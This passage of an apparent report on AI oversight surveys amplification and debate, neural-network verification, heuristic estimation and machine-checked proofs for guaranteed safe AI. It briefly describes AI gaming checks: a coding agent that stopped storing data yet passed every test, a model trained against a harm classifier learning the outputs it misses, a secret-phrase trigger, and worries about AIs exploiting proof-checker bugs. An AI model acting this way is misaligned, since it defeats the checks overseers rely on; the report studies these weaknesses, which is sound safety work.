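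Wentworth answered that the difficulty is largely one of information. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were not competing for credit but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic in which everyone trusted the others to be honest. The housemates still spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price let each person see how much their plans burdened the others, which goodwill alone had not done. These examples are decent evidence that conflicting interests do not explain every coordination problem. They are weaker evidence against HCH, because the housemates fixed their problem by inventing a better procedure, and a tree of copies might do so too.

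Rohin Shah, who was more optimistic about amplification, argued that training a thousand employees in an elaborate procedure takes a thousand times as much effort as training one, but a developer has to teach it to a model only once. Wentworth agreed that this was a real difference and said that researchers should test it. Shah also pointed out that a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2^100 workers, which could use strategies no real bureaucracy can. This didn't persuade Wentworth, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

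The relay's failure is weak evidence for either side, because both expected it. Shah had predicted that ten-minute turns would be close to hopeless on a hard puzzle, since explaining one's progress to someone else, or even to a copy of oneself, takes so long. The most useful suggestion from this exchange seems to be to let the workers run experiments. A test is much more likely than further readers to expose a persuasive falsehood, and Wentworth said he would be considerably more hopeful about a tree whose workers could check their claims against the world.

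### Why companies turned to verifiable rewards

Dai later argued that if amplification can turn a weak reasoner into a strong one, AI companies should be using it to make their models more capable. Instead, they mainly used RLVR, in which a program checks the model's answers. Dai wondered whether language models reason too poorly to be amplified indefinitely, whether people do too, or whether no reasoner can improve without limit just by consulting itself.

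One reply was that reasoning cannot make up for missing evidence. Measuring something is often far easier than deducing it, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until reasoning cannot predict the outcome. A tree of a million pharmacologists could not work out a drug's effect on the liver without data from a trial.

According to the same reply, RLVR retains much of amplification. The model works on a problem for a long time, and training then teaches it to reach successful answers more quickly. In the original proposal, Christiano and colleagues had compared their loop to the training of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. In AlphaZero, a slow search produces better moves than the network alone, and the network learns to imitate the search. They stressed that AlphaZero's training, unlike their own loop, could use the result of each game.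 According to a further reply, though, this kind of training needs a model that is already good at judging which approaches to try. Easily checked problems in mathematics and programming can teach this skill up to about human level and somewhat beyond, but perhaps not much further.

Companies' choice of RLVR is therefore weak evidence against amplification as a method of oversight. When a program can check the answer, developers have no reason to rely on a decomposition that might be wrong. RLVR does show that the cycle of slow thinking and distillation works at scale when something outside the loop corrects it. Public examples of the cycle without such a check are scarce. The start-up Deep Cogito said it had trained its Cogito models by iterated distillation and amplification, according to Clay-Atlas (2025), but explained the method only briefly.

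### Debate as a path through the same tree

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who led much of the early work on debate with human participants, described debate as another way of interacting with the tree of questions and subquestions that amplification implies. Amplification has to answer every branch, either by a call or through a distilled model. In debate, one debater lays out the branches, the opponent chooses the one that looks weakest, and the judge follows only that path.

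For a tree with ten branches and six levels, the debaters would show the judge 60 subclaims, ten at each of six choices, instead of more than a million answers. But the result depends on which branches the opponent chooses. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent doesn't know which branch is false, so the chosen path almost certainly misses it. Amplification doesn't need an opponent who can find the flaw, but its workers have no incentive to look for flaws. A coordinator who receives ten plausible subanswers, one of them wrong, will usually just combine them.

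Amplification and debate also differ in who comes up with the decomposition. In amplification, *H* or a model trained to imitate *H* does this, so the decompositions can be no more ingenious than *H* plus whatever help *H* gets. In debate, each debater produces its own, and training rewards it for finding ones that hold up. Debate might therefore find decompositions that people would not have found, though the theory of debate guarantees a win for the honest side only if a suitable decomposition exists.

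### Which shortage has eased

Researchers used to lack the labour and computation to carry out a known decomposition, but that shortage has largely gone. Ought needed hours of volunteers' time for one reading question, whereas MAKER made more than three million calls to a small model and got every move right. Workers can also spend longer on each task. Ought's participants had 90 seconds or ten minutes each, while agents in 2026 can work for many hours. If each worker can do a day's work instead of ten minutes', a tree needs about one-fiftieth as many workers, which removes between one and two levels if each node has ten branches. Fewer levels mean fewer handovers at which context can be lost or a persuasive error can spread.

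Finding the decomposition is a separate problem. For formal proofs, a program can check that the parts together prove the theorem, so a model can try many ways of splitting it and keep one that works. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite Hilbert, a system that organises four model roles around a proof checker and solves 99.2% of a standard set of formal mathematics problems. For a question like the pharmacologist's, no program can confirm that a list of subquestions is complete, and none of these experiments provides a method for producing a complete list. It is not yet clear whether this makes amplification capability-limited or concept-limited. If stronger models learn to split open questions reliably, it was capability-limited. But if some questions require one mind to consider all the evidence together, as the film reviews and the hardware projects suggest, then the assumption behind amplification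 is false for those questions, and no number of calls will be enough.

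## Checking a neural network on every possible input

Debate and amplification help a judge evaluate one output at a time. A model could pass every check and still misbehave on a prompt that nobody has tried. If someone could check all possible prompts in advance, the drug regulator would know whether any request makes the model invent a study of liver damage.

### The arithmetic of trying everything

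A language model typically has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000^20 (about 10^94) possible prompts of 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. Each additional token multiplies the count by 50,000.

Suppose each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that tested a trillion prompts a second. Together they would test all 20-token prompts in about a minute and a half. Testing all 21-token prompts would take 55 days, all 22-token prompts about 7,500 years, and all 23-token prompts nearly 400 million years. Current models accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

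Better hardware lets a tester run more prompts, but the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the longest prompt length that *B* tests can cover completely is log *B* / log 50,000. Running a million times as many tests therefore adds 1.3 tokens. If computers doubled in speed every year, each extra token would take nearly 16 years.

### Proving a property for a whole region at once

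Neural network verifiers try to find a proof or a counterexample instead of checking inputs one by one. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) define the problem as proving that *P*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*, where *f* is a network, *X* is a region of inputs and *P* is a property. The most studied property is local robustness, where *X* contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most some small amount, and *P* holds if the network gives the image the same label as the photograph.

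The difficulty comes from the network's units. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (it is "off"). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a linear function that standard methods can check quickly, but *n* units have up to 2^*n* on-off patterns.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks could therefore also quickly solve scheduling problems, logic puzzles and thousands of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

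This result concerns the worst case, and actual networks can be easier to check. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype system that advises drones how to avoid collisions. Each network has 2^300, or about 10^90, on-off patterns, but the method could ignore many of the units. It proved, for example, that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

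### A network with two units

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the main techniques on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −2 and 2. Its two units compute *a* = max(0, *s*) and *b* = max(0, −*s*), where *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the output is *y* = −*a* − *b*. The task is to prove that *y* is always greater than −5.

The technique that takes the least compute is to pass a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Since *s* lies between −4 and 4, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 4, so *y* lies between −8 and 0. This doesn't settle the question, because −8 is less than −5. The range is too wide because interval bounds don't account for both units depending on the same *s*. They can't both be 4 at once, since *a* is 4 only when *s* is 4 and *b* is 4 only when *s* is −4.

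Linear bounds keep track of how *a* and *b* each depend on *s*. For *s* between −4 and 4, *a* is at most (*s* + 4)/2 and *b* is at most (−*s* + 4)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *s* and gives *a* + *b* ≤ 4. So *y* is at least −4, which proves the property.

Linear bounds are exact in this example, but in larger networks they are usually somewhat loose. The verifier then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, computes bounds for each, and splits again wherever the bounds are inconclusive. If it had only interval bounds for the small network, it would need just two cases, split on whether *s* is positive. If *s* is positive, *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 4, so *y* is at least −4. Otherwise, *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 4, so *y* is again at least −4.

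The number of cases depends on which range the verifier halves. If it halves the range of *x*₁ instead, interval bounds give only *y* ≥ −6 in each half, so it has to halve the range of *x*₂ as well, which makes four cases. A small colour picture has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would make about 10^925 cases.

Bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) had to use interval bounds instead of linear ones for some inner layers of small networks. The final bounds were practically unchanged in a two-layer network, but were off by up to 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six. Bounds that loose prove nothing, so the verifier has to split more.

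More hardware helps. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided one very wide layer between two graphics processors, which halved the peak memory on each, so a verifier with more processors can load a larger network. The best tools also compute bounds for many thousands of cases at once. But if every case is still unresolved, doubling the hardware allows only one more round of splitting.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

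An annual competition compares the best verifiers on standard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

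That is a high success rate, but the networks are small and the properties simple. The table compares some of these networks by their number of parameters, the values learned during training.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a 30-dimensional box gets the same label |
| Drone collision advice | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule for a range of positions and speeds |
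| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values change slightly |

The largest open language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, which the competition's problem sets have included since 2022. They have more than 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers, which are a closer comparison because language models are also transformers. The people who supplied the vision transformers made them shallow and narrow because ordinary ones are so hard to verify.

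These proofs may cover only a small part of a language system, as the sentence classifier shows. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tiny classifier then detects, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the classifier. It proves that every point in a box around some known paraphrases gets the right label, but another paraphrase might land outside the box.

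Extra computing time also helps unevenly. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to be provably robust. The winning tool still failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 problems when given 1,000 seconds for each. A wider version of one network was slightly more accurate but raised the share of unsettled problems from 6.6% to 14.3%.

AI is making it easier to build verifiers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months, and it scored 97% as many points as the winner. Such help could make it possible to verify larger networks, but the problem would still be NP-complete. Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want each tool to supply a proof that another program can check.

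Two 2026 papers applied such methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simplified networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to interpret it. For single layers, they proved limits on how far the substitute can differ from the original when words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. They say verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

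One proposal is to check a model block by block. The verifier would prove that inputs in one box always lead to outputs in a second box, then use the second box as the input box for the next block. The computation required would then add up from block to block instead of multiplying. So far the proofs cannot be chained, because the input boxes that can be verified are too small to contain everything the previous block might output. At one layer of GPT-2, the box was about five times too small.

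A more basic problem is that the model itself isn't robust. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, and no amount of computation would let a verifier prove that a model is robust when it isn't.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all of GPT-2, but only for tiny changes to the numbers that represent a short input. At one size of change, its method certified for 40% of the samples that the predicted next token would stay the same. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2, because a factor of 1.5 had allowed some false certificates. No false certificates appeared in 450 tests with the larger factor, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none can occur.

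### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

General-purpose verifiers use the network's weights without any explanation of the algorithm it has learned. Someone who understood that algorithm might be able to write a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

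There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so Gross and colleagues could test the models on all of them. They also worked out how the models do the task: each one attends far more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to most. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all inputs. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Type of proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
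|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Similar to the previous row, with a cruder bound on unexplained parts | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof relies on the mathematical fact that if one of these models is right on certain simpler lists, each containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated list they came from. The proof therefore has to check only the simpler lists. This reduces the computation by a factor of four million, and the saving grows with the length of the list. Trying every input takes at least 64 times as much computation for each number added to the list, whereas the computation for the second proof grows only with the square of the list's length.

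The tradeoff is a looser guarantee. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists, even though the models make far fewer. For a model that must never do something catastrophic, a bound on average accuracy provides little assurance unless it is extremely close to 100%.

The loss comes from the parts of the network that nobody has explained. To guarantee a result, a proof has to assume that these parts combine in the worst possible way. Their small errors mostly cancel out in practice, but unless someone can explain why, the proof has to add them up. This makes the guarantee in the last row of the table worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this cancellation, and they consider this a key obstacle for larger models.

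Substituting computation for understanding is therefore possible, but it takes a lot of computation. The method also needed a lot of skilled work, since the team devised 102 proof strategies for a one-layer network. AI could plausibly do much of that work, but it is less clear that it could find short explanations for noise, because they may not exist. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) instead values compact proofs as a test of explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

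### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to avoid the worst-case assumption by giving up certainty. It is developing heuristic arguments, which support a best estimate of a quantity without proving a bound on it. Its *Research update* gives the example of adding up 20 digits, each the sixth digit after the decimal point in the square root of a whole number from 101 to 120. Before anyone calculates a root, a sensible estimate of the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If someone then works out that the first digit is 5, the estimate becomes 90.5.

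The estimator treats the digits as unrelated unless there is evidence that they are related. The same assumption, applied to a neural network, would let unexplained errors cancel out, whereas a proof has to let them add up.

This matters most for rare behaviour. The centre's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that produces a catastrophic output only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18, so estimating it just by running the model would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who had found the three conditions inside the model could estimate each separately, using about three million samples in total.

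But this estimate is right only if the three conditions are independent. If some mechanism in the network makes them all hold at once, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase would contain such a mechanism. A useful estimator must therefore find the important connections in the weights, and there is no guarantee that it has found them all.

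The Alignment Research Center's latest result, from May 2026, is for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it. The networks are simple, with layers of ReLUs and random weights. The algorithm starts with an approximate probability distribution for the inputs and works out how each layer changes it.

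Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of about ε, where *n* is the number of units in each layer. The new algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², so its advantage grows with the width of the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was even larger for rare events. Sampling *N* times gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in *N*, but with a similar amount of arithmetic the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N* to within 30%.

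This is good evidence that an estimate computed from the weights can beat sampling, at least for some networks. But the algorithm scales poorly with depth, and in its current form it often takes longer to run than sampling despite using less arithmetic. It also relies on the weights being random. Training creates specific patterns that the algorithm does not track, and a safety check would need to find those patterns.

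The centre hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which patterns matter and to update it at every step of training, but does not yet have a method for producing this advice. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from the Alignment Research Center, lists another unsolved problem, which is how to handle the inputs that a deployed model receives, since nobody can describe them with a simple formula. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for work on part of the problem, initially for better algorithms on random networks.

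If the missing pieces are found, more computation would improve safety gradually. *The Sweet Lesson* quotes a description of the plan in which an algorithm uses a fixed compute budget to build an explanation of the model one part at a time, taking into account each part's importance. People could learn something useful before the entire network was explained.

The plan depends on the network's behaviour having an explanation that can be found. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents a conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, that an algorithm using the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. The centre's related no-coincidence conjecture is, roughly, that if a computation has a property too surprising to be due to chance, there is a short explanation that a program can check. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the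 Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes testing it on certain random networks. If such conjectures are false for the networks that developers train, some dangerous behaviour may have no explanation that takes less compute to find than the behaviour itself, and the approach would be concept-limited.

### What unlimited computation would leave unsolved

Suppose the regulator had a computer with unlimited speed and memory. She would no longer need bounds, explanations or estimates, because she could run the model on every prompt up to any chosen length and store the outputs, even though the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. But she would still need a program to recognise which outputs were harmful.

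For some properties, this program is easy to write. The rule for the drone networks refers to distances, angles and speeds, all of which are inputs to the network. A rule that a language model must never print a particular password is just as exact. Checking such properties is compute-limited, but for a large model and long prompts, brute force would take more compute than anyone could realistically get, so progress there has to come from better methods.

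Whether the liver report is "harmless", by contrast, depends on whether its claims are true and on what doctors do after reading it. The same paragraph about a toxic dose could help one reader treat a patient and help another poison someone, so a program given only the prompt and the output can't always judge harmlessness correctly. A definition of "harmless" would have to refer to the world outside the network, and proofs about models of that world raise further difficulties. Gross and colleagues' method would also need such a definition, because it can only prove claims about aspects of a model's performance that someone has formally specified.

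One way around this is to use a second network to define what counts as harmful. The competition already includes a similar problem. One network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the two distances agree. But the proof would also succeed if the second network's errors happened to match the first's.

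In the same way, the regulator could use her unlimited computer to prove that no prompt makes the model produce anything a harm classifier would flag. This exact result about the two networks would rule out every kind of harm that the classifier reliably recognises, but not the harmful outputs that it misses. If developers had also used the classifier as the reward in training, the model would have learned to produce those missed outputs.

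## Machine-checked proofs about software and world models

The regulator's unlimited computer could not pick out harmful outputs because nobody could define "harmful" for it. In 2024, David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Steve Omohundro, proposed guaranteed safe AI, a design that starts with the definition. People specify the acceptable effects mathematically, and an AI system may act only if it supplies a proof that its action stays within those limits. The proof covers the action or program the AI submits, so nobody has to prove anything about the network's weights.

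### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The design has three parts, which two of the co-authors discuss in Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier accepts an action or program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

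Specifications can involve probabilities. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for a British research programme, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write the control program for a pump that gives a patient a drug every hour. In the world model, the patient's body clears 20% of the drug between doses. The specification requires that the patient never have more than 10 mg in the body. The AI submits a program that never gives more than 2 mg an hour, along with a proof that it meets the specification. If the patient has *x* mg after one dose, the amount after the next dose is at most 0.8*x* + 2. The patient starts with none, and whenever *x* is at most 10, the next amount is at most 8 + 2 = 10. The amount therefore never exceeds 10 mg, however long the pump runs.

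The verifier only needs to check two lines of arithmetic, not simulate a year of treatment. Omohundro described this division of labour, in which an untrusted AI does the hard work of finding the proof and a simple program checks it. A dishonest AI might win a debate by persuading the judge, but persuasion has no effect on a program that checks arithmetic and logic.

### One small program from specification to proof

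This design is easiest to apply to ordinary software, because the world model only has to describe a computer. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. One task in the benchmark is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of 0s and 1s with the units digit first.

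**Specification.** The value *V* of an empty list is 0. The value of a list with first digit *x* and remaining digits *r* is *x* + 2*V*(*r*), so [0, 1, 1] has the value 6. For any two lists *v* and *w* of 0s and 1s, the program must return a list of 0s and 1s whose value is *V*(*v*) + *V*(*w*).

The program adds two lists of binary digits column by column, as taught in school, with a carry *c* that starts at 0. In each column, it adds the two digits and the carry to get *t*, writes down the remainder when *t* is divided by 2, and carries the whole-number part of *t*/2 to the next column. It pads the shorter list with zeros and writes down the last carry at the end. For example, adding [1, 1] (3) and [0, 1, 1] (6) gives [1, 0, 0, 1] (9).

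**Proof.** The natural approach is to assume that the program is right for shorter lists and show that it must then be right for lists one digit longer. This fails at first, because after one column there may be a carry of 1, while the specification covers only additions that start without a carry. The trick is to prove something stronger: starting with any carry *c*, the result has the value *V*(*v*) + *V*(*w*) + *c*. If both lists are empty, the program writes down *c*, which is correct. Otherwise, let *r* and *s* be the digits that remain after the first column. The value of the result is

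(*t* mod 2) + 2(*V*(*r*) + *V*(*s*) + ⌊*t*/2⌋) = *t* + 2*V*(*r*) + 2*V*(*s*) = *V*(*v*) + *V*(*w*) + *c*.

Setting *c* to 0 gives the specification.

A proof checker confirms that each step follows from a definition or a rule of logic. Finding the stronger claim was the only difficult part, and the checker doesn't have to do that. The proof covers lists of every length, whereas testing every pair of 64-digit lists would take 2^128 runs (about 3 × 10^38).

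A student could write this proof in an afternoon, but a large system has thousands of loops and data structures, many of which need a stronger claim of their own, and a change to the code can break proofs elsewhere. The work has been slow even for specialists. Proofcraft (2026) is a company that works on the proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel. For one family of processors, it finished proving in 2024 that the kernel meets its specification, in 2025 that programs cannot tamper with one another's data, and in August 2026 that they cannot read data without permission.

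Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the effort needed for verification grew so quickly with the size of the system that hardly anyone else could do it.

### How much of the proof AI can now write

In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models thousands of tasks like the binary addition. At least one model succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language succeeded on 68%, 31% and 18%. Dafny and Verus are programming languages that pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, so a model mostly has to add hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, the model has to construct more of the proof itself. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

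Eight months later, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeated part of the Lean test on 423 of the better-specified tasks. The nine original models had together solved about 31% of these.

| Model and method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, original method | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4, original method | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4, improved method, up to 10 calls | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4, improved method, up to 50 calls | 95.0% |
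| GPT-5.4-mini, improved method, up to 50 calls | 57.0% |

The improved method let the model reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search a library of known theorems. Without these aids, the newer model was barely better than the old one, so a researcher who had repeated the 2025 test exactly would have concluded that little had changed.

The benefit of extra computation depended on the model's capability. On the 62 hardest tasks, which include the binary addition, going from 10 calls to 50 raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 19% to 87%, but raised GPT-5.4-mini's only from 13% to 18%. A more elaborate system, in which one agent directed several others, solved only 68% of the full set with GPT-5.4 and 50 calls.

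By autumn 2026, companies were applying AI to proofs about software that people use. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. They had the AI model Claude prove that programs would not crash on any input up to a certain size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 open-source libraries, and bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) described three million lines of proof for the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal.

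### Seventeen million lines checked in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would take more than 20 years.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had to establish:

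1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step of the proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Checking the proof took a modest amount of computation. The theorem's statement fits on one line, but the exported proof took up 61 gigabytes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). One checker went through the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a faster one took just over three minutes on 64.

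An AI could in principle learn to exploit a proof checker's errors, as it could with any other judge. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that powerful AI models led to a burst of newly discovered bugs in Lean's checker and others. Some people worried that an AI might find it easier to exploit such a bug than to write a difficult proof. Breitner had not seen any AI attempt this unless asked, but built con-leche in response. This checker has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, assuming the standard axioms of set theory. Con-leche was the faster of the two checkers that Sutherland timed.

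Judge hacking is therefore a much smaller problem here than in the training experiments with AI judges. Formal logic defines correct reasoning exactly, so people can repair a checker, compare it with other checkers and even prove it correct. Nobody knows how to do that for a judge of research reports.

The Riemann proof shows that AI can do proof work on a scale no human team could match, and that checking the result can take a day. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because proving the Riemann hypothesis requires no world model and experts had already agreed on its exact statement.

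### Proving the wrong statement

Even in mathematics, people can get the formal statement of a theorem wrong. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

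This mistake is harmless, since nobody could prove the false version. Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. A version that covered only *n* = 3 would be true, and a checker would accept its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a proof "was checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

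Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To be sure of what it proved, a person would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

Software specifications have the same weakness. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In the binary addition task, a program that always returned an empty list would have passed if the specification had required only a list of 0s and 1s.

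A specification can also be correct but leave out something everybody took for granted. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) discusses a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This property is essential, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it. Lorica also describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test. A proof that it met the requirements covered by those tests would not have exposed the problem either.

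Defenders of formal methods reasonably reply that a specification is usually much shorter than the code and proof it governs. Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions are part of a library of more than 250,000 lines, which the statement imports. People can also reuse specifications. Thousands of theorems use Mathlib's definitions, and Anthropic could build on tests that programmers had already written. Ammann's programme is developing tools to help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification.

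AI could also write the specification, but someone then has to decide whether it captures what people wanted. If the AI is untrustworthy, checking the specification is another scalable oversight problem, though a much smaller one than reading all the code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that expertise still matters, but the mathematicians' experience supports their argument.

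### How ARIA changed its programme

The programme behind Ammann's thesis, Safeguarded AI, shows what happened to guaranteed safe AI as models improved. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed it with £59 million, and it runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan had three strands:

- Build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs.
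- Fund a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use those tools.
- Apply the results to physical systems such as power grids and supply chains.

Successful demonstrations were meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs about its actions.

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the specialised AI systems, shortly before applications for the funding closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading general-purpose model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the programme needed now seemed likely to be developed without its help, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

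This capability limit eased so fast that funding to remove it was no longer needed. A researcher who started a five-year project in 2024 to train a specialised proof-writing model would probably have wasted much of the effort.

ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let existing projects finish. One first-round team had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that ARIA had planned the programme on the hypothesis that developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available, and that events had falsified this. A gatekeeper offers little protection when anyone can use a powerful model without one.

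The May 2026 thesis also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. In November, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA has also invited teams to attack verified components to find weaknesses.

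The change gives the tools a larger budget, and they will cover a wider range of systems, including computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Cybersecurity projects also produce results sooner than projects on power grids. But while a verified firewall protects a power station from attackers, including AI systems, it doesn't oversee any AI system. ARIA kept the parts of the design that benefit most when proofs are easy to produce and gave up much of its work on the hardest part, building reliable world models of physical systems. The gatekeeper depended on governments and companies agreeing to use one, and its decline had little to do with compute, capability or labour.

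### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the hospital's patient has a damaged liver and clears only 10% of the drug each hour instead of 20%. With 2 mg an hour, the amount in the body passes the 10 mg limit at the seventh dose and climbs towards 20 mg. The verifier correctly accepted the proof as valid, but the patient still gets an overdose because the world model assumed the 20% rate.

Let δ be the probability of harm that the proof allows if the world model is right, and let *m* be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof then guarantees only that

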